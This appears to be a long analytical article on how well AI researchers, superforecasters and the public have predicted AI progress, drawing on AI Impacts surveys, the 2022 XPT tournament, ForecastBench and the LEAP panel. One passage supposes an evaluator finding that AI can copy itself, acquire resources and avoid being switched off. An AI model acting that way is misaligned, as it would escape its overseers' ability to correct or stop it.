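LEAP also collected the forecasters' reasons. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who expected his company, working with mathematicians, to solve one of the problems in the next 12 to 18 months. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved that problem, and his timing was off by about two months. Forecasters who gave low probabilities mostly did not mention the statement, or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics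 Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

The sceptics had reasonable arguments. AI had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but students solve those problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium Prize Problem can take up a whole career. AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Many sceptics thought that systems like the current ones could recombine known methods but would not invent new concepts, and this belief led them to expect too little.

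Some low forecasts, however, partly reflected the prize's rules. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so several forecasters considered 2027 almost impossible, whatever AI could do.

Few people foresaw the speed of progress in mathematics. Todd, who belongs to the panel, had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and ones that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

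AI researchers seem to have considered work like their own particularly difficult. In 2023 the organisers asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over completely. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. These answers are not yet wrong, because mathematicians do more than prove theorems, but proving theorems was presumably a large part of why the job looked safe.

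### Early, late and on time

Mathematics alone would give a misleading picture, because a forecast can prove too cautious before its date arrives but can prove too bold only after the date has passed. By late 2026, a forecast for 2045 could only have turned out too cautious or still be open, and most of the survey's dates have not passed. Any early check will therefore overstate how often AI beat the experts' forecasts.

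The 2016 survey offers some evidence in the other direction, because its forecasts for many tasks looked too optimistic to later respondents. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016, and 3 had earlier ones. Researchers also gave later dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

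That comparison is limited because it sets one forecast against another rather than against actual events. The organisers also kept every task on the list, including any they thought AI had already mastered, and some respondents may have given future dates for things that had already happened.

Todd's review of other forecasts from the past 18 months includes some that were too fast or about right:

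| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: AI advances on a set schedule | AI advanced at 70–90% of the scenario's speed | Late |
| The same scenario: the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion | Early |
| Leaders of AI companies: various advances within six months | They took six to 18 months | Often late |
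| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 | No large effect | On time |

Todd concludes that almost everyone except company leaders expected too little progress in AI. His review starts from his own forecasts and does not sample others systematically, so we cannot tell from it how often each group was wrong. In the last row, forecasters who underestimated what AI could do were still right that the economy would change slowly. Success at predicting either AI's capabilities or its economic effects is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting the other.

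### Who did not answer

About 85% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, so non-response could distort the dates.

The organisers looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women answered at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia at 84%. The lower response from the second group affects the forecast dates, because its members expected machines to match humans sooner. If they made up 40% of the people invited, they would be about 34% of respondents, and restoring the missing 6 points would make the date roughly eight months earlier (6.4% of 11 years). That change is small compared with the 69-year gap between the results from two wordings of the question.

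Differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents are harder to check than differences in academic degrees. A researcher who considers questions about human-level machines silly can ignore the invitation without giving a reason. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their views. She mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested such people could be something like 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure.

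If 10% of non-respondents believed that machines would never match people, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. The 50% date for everyone invited would then be the year in which the respondents' curve reaches about 55%, probably only a few years after the respondents' 50% date. This calculation assumes that the other non-respondents think like the respondents, which nobody has shown.

In the 2023 survey, 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the last page, and on average 96% answered each ordinary question they saw. About one in ten skipped the question about when AI would be able to do the job of an AI researcher, more than skipped any other question.

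The 2019 survey provides an outside check because AI Impacts did not run it. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 researchers contacted took part, or about 20%. Horowitz reports that people newly contacted in 2019 had similar views on progress to those who had answered in 2016. The two organisations' surveys had different response rates but produced almost the same date for human-level machines. They differed more on danger, with the median probability of an extremely bad outcome at 2% in the 2019 survey and 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023.

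### Who runs the survey, and what the respondents know

Critics also suspect that an organisation concerned with existential risk, and funded by people who share that concern, would favour alarming results. Grace replies that money for the work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the funding goes to paying respondents, to reduce the bias that critics worry about.

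This answers the charge about funders better than the one about the organisers, who could slant a survey towards their own interests without outside pressure. There is little evidence that they slanted the dates, though. The summary of the 2023 study gives both 2047 and 2116, and anyone who wanted to frighten the public would have left out 2116. The organisers also had test respondents think aloud while answering, to check whether people understood the questions as intended. The code is public, so a reader who distrusts the organisers can rerun the analysis.

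The objection about expertise is more serious, and Grace and colleagues largely accept it. They describe their respondents as experts in AI with no known unusual skill at forecasting. They see the wide disagreement and large framing effects as signs that the forecasts are not accurate across the whole range of questions. But they argue that averages of many poor guesses can still be fairly good, and that people who know the technology are among the best placed to guess.

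Averaging removes only the errors that people do not share. On mathematics, researchers mostly erred in the same direction, so asking 20,000 of them instead of 1,580 would have given much the same date. Surveys are easier to defend by comparison with the alternatives, which were not clearly better. Several formal models of AI progress from before 2024, based on such things as the computing power of brains, gave median dates between 2052 and some time after 3000 for similar milestones. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave earlier dates, with a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by 2025.

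Skill at forecasting does not seem to have been enough either. In Todd's review, superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did.

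## A 2022 forecasting tournament, scored three years later

Todd compared superforecasters with AI experts informally, but a tournament held just before the release of ChatGPT allows a more careful comparison. As Williams reports in a summary written with the organisers, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100 and beyond. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, studies how people forecast and how they could do it better. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

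### Rewarding forecasts about the year 2100

The experts came from universities, companies and think tanks. About 500 people applied, and assistants used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director calls the resulting group a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project.

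Both groups were unusual in other ways. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quotes in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the risks were too small to be worth forecasting. The most worried experts may have stayed away too, because they preferred to work on reducing the risks.

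The forecasts came in four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They could then revise them.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more.

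Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. They also explained their reasoning. Teammates voted on which explanations and comments were most useful, and the winners received cash.

For questions with early deadlines, the institute set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone to work harder today, so for later dates it used *reciprocal scoring*, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants gave their own probability, then guessed the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts.

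Karger describes an experiment that supports this method. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. They paid the first group nothing extra for accuracy, rewarded the second for answers close to the truth, and rewarded the third for answers close to the superforecasters'. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unrewarded group. But the questions had short deadlines, and superforecasters' answers are a good substitute for the truth only on questions that superforecasters forecast well.

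### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on the question are

$$(0.023-1)^2\approx 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.086-1)^2\approx 0.84.$$

Answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups were badly wrong, and the experts' lead was small compared with either group's error.

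The ranking of the two groups means even less. If AI had fallen a few marks short of gold that summer, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, so the superforecasters would have come first. The experts gave the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6% against 2.3%), which is weak evidence in the experts' favour.

The institute reports the probabilities that both groups gave to the progress that occurred on three other tests of AI as well:

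| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Turning the first three rows into Brier scores would be misleading. Participants forecast how well AI would do on these tests, and the percentages presumably give the chance they assigned to a result at least as good as the actual one. The analysts could choose that threshold only after they knew the result. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would give such results less than a 25% chance a quarter of the time. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is therefore hardly an error, while the superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU is a fairly large one.

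It is more telling that AI beat expectations on all four. If the results were independent, reliable forecasters who had given each one a 43.5% chance or less would see all four happen about 4% of the time. If they had given each one 20.1% or less, they would see this about 0.2% of the time. But all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so together they are closer to a single surprise than to four separate ones.

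The number of experts is another reason for caution. Hadshar reports that only five and nine AI experts answered two other questions, about when advanced AI will arrive, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If as few experts answered the questions in the table, one or two people with different views could have shifted the result noticeably.

Still, superforecasters underestimated AI in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *The Extinction Tournament* notes that their median estimate for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. A leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

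The post also quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He found that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Anyone who dismissed such hype in the previous 75 years would usually have been right. Relying on past cases works well for forecasting elections and commodity prices, but it fails when the pattern changes.

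### The same experts' optimism failed on climate technology

On AI, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters because they expected faster progress. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but that made them less accurate.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Climate experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
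| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups were far too optimistic, and the experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, which would fit the desirability bias that Bonaccorsi and colleagues describe. If so, the AI experts may have done better partly because their field happened to speed up. Comparing forecasts across many technologies, including several that stalled, would show how much of their lead came from knowledge.

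### How accurate were experts, superforecasters and the public?

Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individuals' scores vary, and was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, someone that far above the middle does better than 57% of participants, compared with 50% for someone in the middle.

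This doesn't prove the groups are equally skilled, because a tournament with 38 questions, many of them related, could have missed a moderate difference. The average also combines opposite results on AI and climate technology, so a tournament with more AI questions might have put the experts ahead.

Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. Few other studies have measured the accuracy of lay forecasters on such questions, and this result gives little reason to think they forecast as well as specialists.

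But a lack of knowledge cannot explain the whole gap. Williams describes the public sample as college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, who completed a separate survey with only some of the tournament's questions. The other participants had months to look things up, argue with teammates and revise their answers, and could earn money for accuracy. A fairer test would give a random half of a public sample the same time, pay and teams. The people surveyed were also more educated than the general population, whose accuracy could differ from theirs.

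Some of the public's answers suggest that people did not check their forecasts for consistency. Williams gives each group's median forecast for the year of human extinction and for the number of people born from 2023 onwards. The last column, calculated for comparison, shows how many people would be born by that year if births continued at the current rate of roughly 130 million a year.

| Group | Year of extinction | Future births | Births at the current rate |
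|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 15,000 | 500 billion | 1,690 billion |
| Experts | 6261 | 135 billion | 550 billion |
| Public | 2500 | 9 billion | 62 billion |

At the current rate, 9 billion births would take only about 70 years, so the public's two medians are hard to reconcile. One reader of Williams's summary suggests that people imagined a particular disaster and wrote down its year, without considering how likely it was. The two medians can also come from different people, and birth rates may fall. The superforecasters' and experts' figures also differ from the current rate, but by a factor of three or four, compared with seven for the public.

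### Better than most individuals, but not better than a straight line

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If individual accuracy followed a bell curve, the median forecast would be more accurate than about 84% of individuals. Choosing experts over superforecasters, or the reverse, would have improved accuracy much less.

Pooling did not rescue the Olympiad forecast, however, because most participants seem to have made the same error.

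The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the "no change" rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 possible disasters a 5% chance. If none happens, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0025, while a rule that always answers 0% gets a perfect 0, even though the forecaster may have been right about the risks. If one of the 20 disasters does happen, the forecaster scores 0.0475 and the rule 0.05. That advantage is tiny, so it takes a great many questions to show that someone's forecasts of rare events are better than always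 answering 0%.

The two rules are therefore useful for checking claims of forecasting skill, but they are a poor guide to when something new will happen. The "no change" rule, taken literally, implied zero chance that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal.

### What four months of argument changed

The tournament was also meant to show whether people who disagree about the end of humanity can persuade each other. Karger gives these medians for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

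| | Alone, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely. The remaining difference would matter a great deal to a government comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm.

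It is also unclear whether persuasion narrowed the gap. Karger warns that news during those months could have made experts less worried, and that the usual significance test wrongly treats participants as independent. Another reader of the institute's announcement cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the more worried experts dropped out more often, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

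The tournament's organisers conclude in their journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), that neither side materially changed the other's views. Participants offer practical explanations. One, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, recalls that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question, and that their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted to set up calls because written comments were poorly suited to such a complicated subject. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions instead of concentrating on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would surpass people.

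Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological reason. Forecasters have to be careful when events will soon show who was right, but when forecasting for 2100 they can look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. In support, they report that people strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

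That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should give low probabilities for the next few years and high ones for later. Sceptics and worried forecasters were also equally safe from embarrassing feedback.

A later project tested whether more discussion would narrow the disagreement. Its 22 participants were in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates converged very little. Poor communication in the original tournament therefore probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

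Superforecasters and experts in the original tournament agreed more about where to direct resources. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that participants had to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why good short-run forecasters did not agree about extinction

The institute had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But it found that participants who were more accurate on those questions did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

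One reason is that optimists and pessimists expected a similar near future. The original report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found little or no difference between their forecasts of AI performance on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030. Scoring such similar forecasts can't show which side is more accurate. Karger predicted before the scoring that this might happen, because a flat line and an exponential curve look alike near the start.

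Chance also makes a link between accuracy and views on AI risk hard to detect, because a score from a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill. Most of the questions were not about AI, so someone could score well by being right about nuclear weapons and hydrogen while misjudging language models completely. Researchers could next test whether accuracy on the AI questions alone goes with a particular view of AI risk, though four related surprises would also be weak evidence.

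Extinction also depends on much more than how capable AI becomes. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures cover only those who took the survey.) Even when both groups assumed the same technical progress, the experts' estimate was six times as high. Hadshar's list of what the teams argued about includes questions that a mathematics test score can't settle, such as whether AI would have any reason to harm people, whether governments would regulate it successfully, and whether it could reach the millions who live in remote places.

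The 22 people in the later project looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their forecasts closer together. The best question they found would, on average, narrow their 25-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Both sides would worry if an independent evaluator found that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave the finding only about a 1% chance.

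Much of their dispute turned out to be about timing. Both sides gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Waiting until 2100 would not settle much either, because the forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and survival would hardly favour one over the other. The superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% would get a Brier score of 0.00001 and the experts' 3% a score of 0.0009. Survival is only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' forecast as on the experts'.

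Reciprocal scores are now available, and the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This might be a reason to trust the lower figures, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

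The public's extinction forecasts are even harder to interpret. In the experiment with rare events that Grace discussed, several hundred people from Prolific first gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI, which fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts. After they saw the examples of rare events, their median was one in 30 million. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people again chose the lowest number available. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely", in which case nobody should use either 2% or one in 30 million as a probability in a calculation.

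More XPT questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered the question.

### A second measure, and the arrival of AI forecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing test of forecasting by AI systems and people. It also compares superforecasters with the public. Every night, software collects new questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites and writes others from public data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. AI systems answer 1,000 questions in each round. For comparison, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of them.

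Superforecasters again did better than the public. The Brier score of their median forecasts was about a fifth lower, a difference of only around 0.02, and both groups did far better than if they had answered 50% to every question. The gap looks smaller than in the XPT, though the units differ. One likely reason is that ForecastBench compares the two groups' medians, which cancels out many of the public's individual errors, whereas the XPT figure seems to describe how well individual members of the public did. If so, a group of lay people may produce a respectable median forecast even when its members forecast poorly individually.

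The scoring may also have narrowed the gap. Until a market question is resolved, ForecastBench compares each forecast with the market's latest estimate, which rewards people who agree with the crowd even if the crowd turns out to be wrong. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard now also adjusts for question difficulty and reports results from 0% to 100%, where an uninformed guess scores 50%.

In the 2024 results, the best language models roughly matched the public's median forecast and did significantly worse than the superforecasters' median. When the Forecasting Research Institute updated the benchmark in 2025, it quoted two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system that was indistinguishable in accuracy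 from superforecasters on a set of ForecastBench questions. AI systems roughly matched top human forecasters in 2026, as Cowen had expected.

The comparison may even understate what the systems can do. A reader of the institute's update objected that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. A model that ties with such a crowd is probably more accurate than most of its members, given how much the median improved on individuals in the XPT.

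These tests provide little evidence about AI's effects on society, however. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings, and a series of Metaculus contests for forecasting bots for including questions about podcast rankings. It also notes that skill in one subject does not necessarily carry over to another. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad is an example, and an AI system with an excellent record on chess ratings could make the same kind of mistake.

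## A panel of experts, superforecasters and the public, asked repeatedly since 2025

In the 2022 tournament, the public answered only a shorter, separate survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years, puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month. The Millennium Prize forecasts described earlier came from this panel. Participants give probabilities, dates or quantities, explain their reasoning in writing, and can win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Because the same people answer each time, the organisers can see who changes their mind.

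### Who takes part

The first three survey waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Murphy and colleagues wanted experts whom a government would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited researchers, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks, among others. This group is broader than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, which selected people who had published AI research.

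The organisers listed about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one survey. The panel's other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations and similar routes. In the first wave, 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the group the organisers originally meant to reach. Employees of leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% compared with 18%.

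To correct for this, the organisers gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, a standard method in opinion polling. After weighting, the two shares were 12% and 16%, so an answer from a lab employee counted about twice on average. The typical forecast did not change, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations. This eases the concern about the overrepresentation of effective altruists, but, as in the deliberative polls, weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

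Most members of the public group had already taken part in the institute's earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks, so they are more willing than most people to think about forecasts. The organisers recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people with only a high school education, and weighted the answers to match the American population in age, income, party and other characteristics.

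| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Pay per survey, without prizes | $167 | $83 | $8 |

Careless answers don't seem to explain why the public's forecasts are low. Murphy and colleagues checked this with 832 members of the public whose accuracy they knew from an earlier project, comparing the more accurate half with the less accurate half. The two groups didn't differ significantly on half of the forecasts. Where they did differ, the more accurate group expected less progress slightly more often than it expected more.

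### How far apart the groups are

The first three waves included 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. Superforecasters expected less than the experts in 26% and more in 4%, and the difference was not statistically significant in 69%.

These percentages make superforecasters look closer to the experts than they are, because a small difference is much easier to detect among 1,400 people than among 60. Murphy and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on group size. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert expects faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, and faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. The groups overlap so much that a person's group is a poor predictor of their forecast. The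 experts' fields mattered even less. Economists and AI company employees, for example, gave much the same answers.

Some of the medians are nevertheless far apart:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | Similar to experts | 10% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

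The participants' written reasons help to explain such gaps, although the organisers sorted them by high or low forecast, not by group. One participant with a high forecast for driverless cars started from Waymo's fleet of 1,500 cars and the company's plan for 3,500 by 2026. Growth at that rate would give Waymo 104,000 cars by the end of 2030, or 18% of rides, close to the experts' median. If the fleet grew by a factor of 1.8 a year after 2027 instead of 2.3, the share would be about 8%, the superforecasters' median. The gap between the two groups may therefore reflect a modest difference in expected growth rates rather than a dispute about whether the technology works.

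Participants with low forecasts cited the industry's long record of broken promises, the trouble with snow and ice, and the work of adapting the cars to each new city. Superforecasters often argue from past cases, as in the first of these reasons, and such arguments misled them about AI in 2022.

On the use of AI at work, participants with high forecasts pointed out that office software now comes with AI built in, so people will use it without deciding to. Those with low forecasts replied that organisations change slowly and that bartenders and plumbers have little use for AI. The public's median might be lower partly because a sample of the public includes more people with such jobs than a sample of experts does.

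### Agreement about 2026, disagreement about the 2030s

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the longest task it completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last two are calculated from them, using the middle of each year as the date.

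| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time until the end of 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Implied doubling time after that | 3 years | 15 months | 7 years |

The three groups agreed about the current trend but disagreed about how long it would last. If the pace each group expected for 2026 continued, all three forecasts would reach eight-hour tasks in late 2027. But every group expected progress to slow, and the public expected it almost to stop.

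The format may have contributed to this. Participants saw the current record before they answered, and a forecast for only eight months ahead is likely to stay close to it. A question that asks for a year doesn't provide such a starting point. In the AI Impacts surveys, people also gave different forecasts when asked for a year than when asked for a probability.

In the same wave, the organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a commercially available system that does nearly all non-physical work better than 90% of professionals at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In its headline, the institute gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast, but that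 date assumes AGI will arrive. Combining the experts' 80% with their median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050 ($0.8\times0.5$), and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

### Who changed their mind

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants spread their probability over the levels of a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. These are the average levels that people who answered both times expected:

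| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most, halving the gap between them and the experts. The public's forecasts hardly changed, so the gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. The reason is unclear, but members of the public may have followed the year's advances less closely, or heard of them and not thought that better software would change society much.

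Individual estimates changed more than the averages show. Over nine months, about 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. People evidently drew opposite conclusions about AI's importance from the same news.

Experts and superforecasters were also more hopeful about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, with 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expecting it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But about two thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In the German survey described earlier, the public was much more pessimistic than experts about relationships and loneliness. The two surveys differ in country, date and wording, so experts' views may not have moved closer to the public's.

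### The public is less hopeful but expects fewer disasters

In Wave 9, from May to June 2026, participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median estimates were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

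This is surprising because the public is the group least hopeful about AI. One possible explanation is that people who expect AI to advance slowly also expect it to control fewer dangerous things. The German public, too, thought most developments less likely than experts did, including several unpleasant ones. Another possible explanation is that the public didn't think of the main causes. The panel thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and someone who knows AI mainly as a chatbot may not think of power grids. Both explanations are guesses, but a survey could test the second by first showing half of the public respondents a list of possible causes.

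The panel's experts were less alarmed than the Delphi panel of 272 experts. They gave a major event, if one occurred, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which combined with the 62% makes about 16%. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by September 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities alone, although its definition of catastrophe started at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Both panels were well qualified, yet the Delphi panel gave a higher probability to the rarer event. Part of the gap may be due to the Delphi panel's use of volunteers, but the gap also shows how much expert forecasts depend on which experts answer and how the organisers ask.

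For a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, experts gave a median of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The organisers also asked for this probability under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030:

| Chance of such a disaster (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
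|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected the accidents to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

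Participants also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A participant who had foreseen that governments would soon start blocking access to powerful models would therefore not yet be scored as correct, despite being right in substance.

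### Scoring the panel

The organisers plan to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolve but do not seem to have published a full accuracy report. In his informal comparison of October 2026, Todd ranks both the public and the superforecasters behind the experts. The table compares the groups' medians with the outcomes that Todd and the institute have reported. FrontierMath here means the three easier tiers of the mathematics test, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems.

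| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | Below 23% | Below 23% | At least 33% |
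| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

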